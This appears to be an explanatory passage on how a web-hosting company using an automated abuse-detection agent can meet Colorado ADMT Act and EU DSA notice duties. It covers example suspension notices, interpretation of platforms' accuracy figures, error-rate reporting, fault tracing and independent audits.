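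It's uncertain when anyone will enforce these requirements. The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, and the court's order in that case extends to the act that replaced it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted, until about 18 December, to ask the court to block the act. The attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and xAI may never file it. The order, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also covers violations that occur during the pause, so the attorney general apparently couldn't pursue those later.

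Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify and review, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a first violation if it can be fixed. The attorney general's department has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to comply, but it is right that a company could not use a promise in a cover letter as a defence in court.

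### The European statement of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does reach the hosting company if it has customers in the EU. Article 17 applies to hosting services of every size, including web hosts. When a host suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give the customer a statement of reasons containing:

- the restriction, with its duration and territory where relevant
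- the facts behind it, including whether someone's complaint prompted it
- any use of automated means in detecting the content or making the decision
- the law or the contract term, and why the content breaches it
- the ways to challenge the decision

The statement is due by the time the restriction starts, whereas Colorado allows 30 days. The shop was offline for about 68 hours, so a notice on day 30 would have arrived almost four weeks after E-12 restored the site.

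Online platforms, such as social networks, must also send a copy without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission, but web hosts normally don't have to.

### A notice for the shop's owner

The company could have sent this invented notice at 14:02 on 14 September. The numbers are for the explanation that follows.

> (1) At 14:02 today we suspended account 4471, and your site will stay offline everywhere until we lift the suspension. (2) Someone complained that one of your pages imitates a bank's login page, which our terms forbid. (3) An automated agent examined the page and our system suspended the account; no employee checked first. (4) The agent's stated reason is that the page shows a bank's logo and asks for a password, but its address is not the bank's. (5) In our latest random check of 100 suspensions made this way, 30 were wrong. (6) If you think this one is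 wrong, you can reply with the number D-20731, and an employee who can restore your site will look at the page and at anything you send. (7) You can also ask for the data we used and correct it, or go to court.

| Sentence | Why it is there | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner needs to know what happened and that it won't end by itself | Account, action, execution result |
| 2 | She can't dispute an unnamed breach; the real notice should link to the page and the clause | Input, rule |
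| 3 | Both laws ask about the role of automation, and she may assume that a person looked | What selected the action, human review |
| 4 | It gives her something specific to answer, such as "that is the bank's own plug-in" | Reasons |
| 5 | It tells her that an objection has a realistic chance | Outcomes and audit probabilities of other decisions |
| 6 | The number leads the employee to the stored evidence, and the employee has the power to change the result | Decision identifier |
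| 7 | Her rights don't depend on the company agreeing with her | None; fixed text |

Sentence 1 should go out only after the execution result confirms the suspension. The malware site's suspension timed out, so its operator would otherwise have received notice of a suspension that hadn't happened.

The software can fill in this notice from the record without a language model. If the company has a model write a friendlier version, someone has to check it for claims the record doesn't support, such as "after careful review".

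### Should the customer see the 95%?

The notice leaves out the agent's confidence of 0.95, which triggered the suspension. There is a good case for including it. The owner could then see that the company acted on an estimate, compare that estimate with the 0.9 threshold and argue that the threshold is too low. Telling her only that the system "detected" a fake login page makes an estimate sound like a fact. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), Colorado's October draft would require notices to disclose any score or inference the company used. In an example from the earlier August proposal, described in National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), a rejected job applicant is told that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

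The objection to giving customers the agent's confidence figure is that the figure is wrong. When the hosting company's agent reports 95% confidence in a suspension, the random audit finds the suspension justified only 70% of the time. An innocent owner who reads "95%" may conclude that an appeal is hopeless. If she forwards the notice to her bank or her business partner, they will probably conclude that she runs a scam. The notice would accurately report the agent's figure, but the company knows that readers will take it as the chance of guilt and that the actual chance is lower.

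Giving the exact confidence in each notice also helps abusers. Someone who runs fake login pages could open several accounts, vary the page slightly and compare the notices to see which changes lower the confidence. The overall error rate for suspensions doesn't give them this feedback.

So the measured error rate is the better number for the first notice. But it describes a group of decisions rather than the owner's case, and the company has to choose the group. In the audit, half of the suspended online shops were innocent, compared with a sixth of the other suspended customers, so the 30% figure understates the chance that the shop owner is innocent. The figure for shops comes from only 40 cases, however, and the company should confirm it with a larger sample before printing it. The rate also has to come from an audit of the same release and rule. If no such audit exists, sentence 5 should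 read "We have not yet measured how often these suspensions are wrong."

The company should still disclose the agent's confidence if the owner asks for it or a law requires it, giving both figures in one sentence: "The agent put the probability at 95%, but only about 70% of such suspensions have proved right." EU data protection law also supports disclosure, because it includes a right to an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the 95% figure was part of that procedure.

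Managers may well resist telling customers that 30 in 100 suspensions are wrong. If the company is too embarrassed to tell them, it should stop suspending accounts without a human check.

### Accuracy figures from the large platforms

Article 15 of the DSA requires online intermediaries, except small ones, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

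Until recently, each platform chose its own format. The Commission's common templates took effect on 1 July 2025, and the first harmonised reports, published in early 2026, cover the second half of 2025. They ask for three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all items the system judged correctly.
- **Precision** is the share of the items it marked as violations that really were violations.
- **Recall** is the share of the real violations that it marked.

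Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight platforms in May. The platforms calculated these figures themselves:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
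| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

TikTok's 97.6% figure means that about 2.4% of the items its systems marked as violations were not violations. TikTok reported taking 258.69 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If 2.4% of those actions were wrong, that would be about 6.2 million mistakes.

Precision covers only the cases the system marked, so it doesn't show how many it missed. The hosting company's agent returned "abusive" in 2,000 of 10,000 cases. According to the weighted audit, it was right in 1,410 of them, so its precision is 70.5%. But it also returned "not abusive" for about 1,340 abusive sites, so its recall is 1,410 / 2,750, or 51%. The company could raise precision by having the agent return "abusive" only in the clearest cases, but the agent would then miss even more abusive sites.

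Precision also depends on which cases the platform tested. If TikTok's three percentages describe the same set of cases, they determine what that set looked like. Per 1,000 cases, simple arithmetic gives:

| | Marked as a violation | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 904 | 60 | 964 |
| Harmless | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Total | 926 | 74 | 1,000 |

Because 96.4% of the cases broke the rules, a system that marked every case as a violation would have had a precision of 96.4%. The actual system was wrong more often than right on the 36 harmless cases. A set like this could come from content that someone had already flagged as suspicious, in which case the results would be very weak evidence of how the system treats ordinary posts.

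The calculation fails if TikTok averaged its figures across countries or drew them from different samples. Snapchat must have done something similar, because it reported 84% accuracy alongside 94% precision and 95% recall. On a single set of cases, that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 89% or higher. Readers can't resolve this because the percentages come without case counts.

Accuracy is the least informative of the three measures when violations are rare. YouTube's figures for user content are consistent with each other if about 1.1% of items broke the rules. Among 100,000 items, the system would then find about two of roughly 1,080 violations and still be right 98.9% of the time. Recall this low may reflect an unusual definition, since the figure for advertisements is nearly 100%.

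The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, has criticised missing metrics in this reporting, and Trujillo and colleagues found many gaps. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn. Snapchat said it reported by country because it doesn't generally track the language of content. In a country where people speak several languages, a breakdown by country won't show that a system fails on one of them.

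The study's most useful test compares each platform's report with the individual statements it sent to the Commission's database, 630 million of them from the eight platforms. The two sources should roughly agree, because they describe the same actions. For actions taken on the platform's own initiative under its terms, they often didn't:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
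|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their individual statements in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it supposedly made the decisions on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues rated X's database entries 1 out of 5 and its reports 4.67, and they suspect that separate teams handle the two.

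These differences in counts and labels are why the hosting company should produce its individual notices and its periodic report from the same log, so that anyone can check one against the other. They don't show that any platform's precision figure is false.

### The hosting company's own error statement

A single percentage would have the same defects as the platforms' figures. The company could instead publish this invented statement:

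> In September 2026 our agent handled 10,000 abuse reports. Our system suspended 1,000 accounts without a human check. Outside experts who had not seen the agent's verdicts examined a random sample of 100 of these suspensions and found 30 wrong. The true share is probably between 22% and 40% (95% interval), or roughly 220 to 400 customers. Our system also closed 8,000 reports without a human check. The experts examined a random sample of 800 of these and found that 134 were about abusive sites (17%, 95% interval 14% to 20%). Of the suspended customers, 100 appealed and 60 succeeded. Appeals do not measure our error rate, because most innocent customers do not appeal.

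The statement gives the experts' result as "30 of 100" rather than "30%" because readers need the sample size to recalculate the interval. It specifies "without a human check" because including cases that a human decided would change the rate. It covers the closed reports because people harmed by errors in them rarely find out and so can't complain.

The reported error rate depends on the denominator. The same 300 wrongful suspensions are only 3% of all decisions, and a company that picks the denominator each quarter will be tempted to pick the one that gives the smallest figure. It should fix the definition in advance and, if it changes it, publish the rate under both definitions for a while.

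If the company replaced the model or the rule during the month, it should give separate figures for each version. It should also leave out breakdowns so fine that they identify someone, such as one wrongful suspension of a florist in a town of 3,000.

### Finding everyone a fault touched

Suppose the company discovers in October that prompt 17 makes the agent mistake a bank's payment plug-in for a fake login page. The company then has to find the people this mistake affected.

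1. **Select by version.** The company retrieves every record that contains prompt 17. In this example, that is all 10,000 decisions made in September.
2. **Check the dates.** The first and last of these records show when the fault was active. Dates alone would be a poor filter, because a company may introduce a new prompt gradually. If prompts 17 and 18 ran side by side for three days, about 1,000 decisions fall in that period, and only the version field separates them.
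3. **Select by consequence.** The system suspended 1,000 of the accounts. The company should include those it has since restored, because they were offline too. It should also include the 1,000 cases that went to a human, since some reviewers may have followed the agent.
4. **Search the stored evidence.** The plug-in's name appears in a page's source code, so the company can search the saved copies for it. Suppose it finds the name in 250 of the 1,000 suspended sites.
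5. **Find the people.** The account number leads to the customer. Someone who complained about a closed report may have no account, and the company can reach them only if the record leads to the complaint.

Step 4 makes the review faster, but it finds only errors with this one cause. The September audit suggests that about 200 of the 300 wrongful suspensions affected online shops. Even if the plug-in caused all of those, step 4 would miss about 100 other wrongly suspended customers.

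The experts who audited a sample of the suspensions identified 30 of an estimated 300 wrongly suspended customers. The other 270 or so are among the 900 suspensions outside the sample. The company can't use the log to rank those 900 by likelihood of error, because the agent stated the same confidence of 0.95 for all of them. To reach every wrongly suspended customer, the company has to either re-review all 900 or notify all 1,000 customers.

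Reviewing the cases again before notifying customers is better if it's quick. At 20 minutes a case, 900 cases take 300 hours, or about two weeks for four people. They should start with the 250 sites that contain the plug-in and are still offline. Notifying everyone is faster, but it would also tell about 700 customers who did run abusive sites that the company doubts its decision. If the review will take more than a few days, the company should still notify customers who are waiting, because the innocent ones are losing sales.

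A notice sent before the review is finished has to be honest about what the company doesn't know:

> Between 1 and 30 September, a fault in our automated agent caused some wrongful suspensions. We suspended your account in that period. We do not yet know whether your suspension was one of the wrongful ones. An employee will check it by 16 October and write to you with the result, whatever it is.

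The last three words matter. If the company writes only to customers it clears, the others will wait for an answer that never comes.

### How soon to tell people

Notice can take months to arrive. The portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

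The 84 days consist of two delays with different remedies. OpenAI took more than six weeks to discover the access, and only better monitoring or earlier review of the logs can shorten that kind of delay. It then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the affected party, depending on which day in August it discovered the access. During that time, it could have sent a short first notice while it continued investigating.

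A fault notice should give three dates: when the fault began to affect people, when the company discovered it, and when the company is writing. The first date comes from the decision log. The company has to record the discovery date separately, because discovering a fault doesn't create an entry in that log. Without the discovery date, nobody can tell whether the company was slow to detect the fault or slow to disclose it.

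The hosting company could set a deadline for the first notice, such as three days after confirming a fault. The first notice will sometimes be wrong about the number of people affected. The company should correct it in a dated update and leave the original in place, as it does with decision records.

### What a notice may leave out

The DSA allows a statement of reasons to name the person who complained only where strictly necessary. Even without the name, quoting the complaint may identify that person, for example if only one neighbour ever saw the page. The company can usually describe the claim ("someone reported that the page imitates a bank") without quoting it.

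Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information from customers than companies tend to assume. The shop's seven-sentence notice, for example, doesn't reveal how its agent works. Colorado's act lets a company withhold trade secrets but requires it to tell the customer that it has withheld something, which the customer can then take to a regulator. A developer that withholds information from the business using its tool must likewise notify that business.

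For a company whose job includes catching criminals, the most serious reason to limit what a notice discloses is that the details can help abusers. An operator who reads "we suspended you because the page loads a script from this address" learns which line to change. Colorado's act exempts disclosures that would compromise legally required security or fraud-prevention programmes, and Article 17 of the DSA requires no statement for deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as bulk spam. But the company doesn't know who is an abuser when it suspends someone, and about 30 of every 100 people who receive a deliberately vague notice are innocent and need the details to defend themselves.

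A workable compromise is to describe what is visible on the page and leave out how the agent found it. Anyone can see the logo, the password form and the address, so mentioning them reveals little. The list of scripts the agent searches for can stay in the file, where an employee or an outside reviewer can examine it.

### Who checks the company's figures

A company that reports its own errors has an incentive to find few of them, because it loses customers if its error rate is high. It also chooses the experts, decides what counts as wrong and pays for the audit. It can lower the published rate without lying by sending the experts only cases with complete evidence, dropping the "could not be established" cases or treating unappealed suspensions as correct. Treating unappealed suspensions as correct would by itself reduce September's rate from 30% to 6%.

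The reply is an outside audit. The DSA already requires very large platforms to undergo one at least once a year, at their own expense. For the hosting company, a much smaller version would do:

- The auditor draws the sample itself, after the month has ended, from the numbers that the complaint form assigned before the agent saw the reports. The company then can't omit a case by not logging it.
- The auditor's own experts judge the cases, without seeing the agent's verdicts.
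- The company agrees beforehand to publish the counts, including the cases the experts couldn't decide.
- The auditor keeps the log's latest fingerprint, so that nobody can rewrite September in November.

The company pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. Publishing the counts and the method limits this leniency, because another expert can repeat the work on a few dozen of the same cases. The auditor also depends on the evidence the company stored. If the page viewer saved a blank screen, an outside expert can't judge the case any better than an employee could.

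An outside audit of 100 suspensions and 800 closures every month would be expensive for a small host. The host could have its own staff do the monthly audits and pay an outsider to re-judge 100 of those cases twice a year. If the outsider disagrees with the staff much more often than two of the host's experts disagree with each other, the published error rates need correcting.
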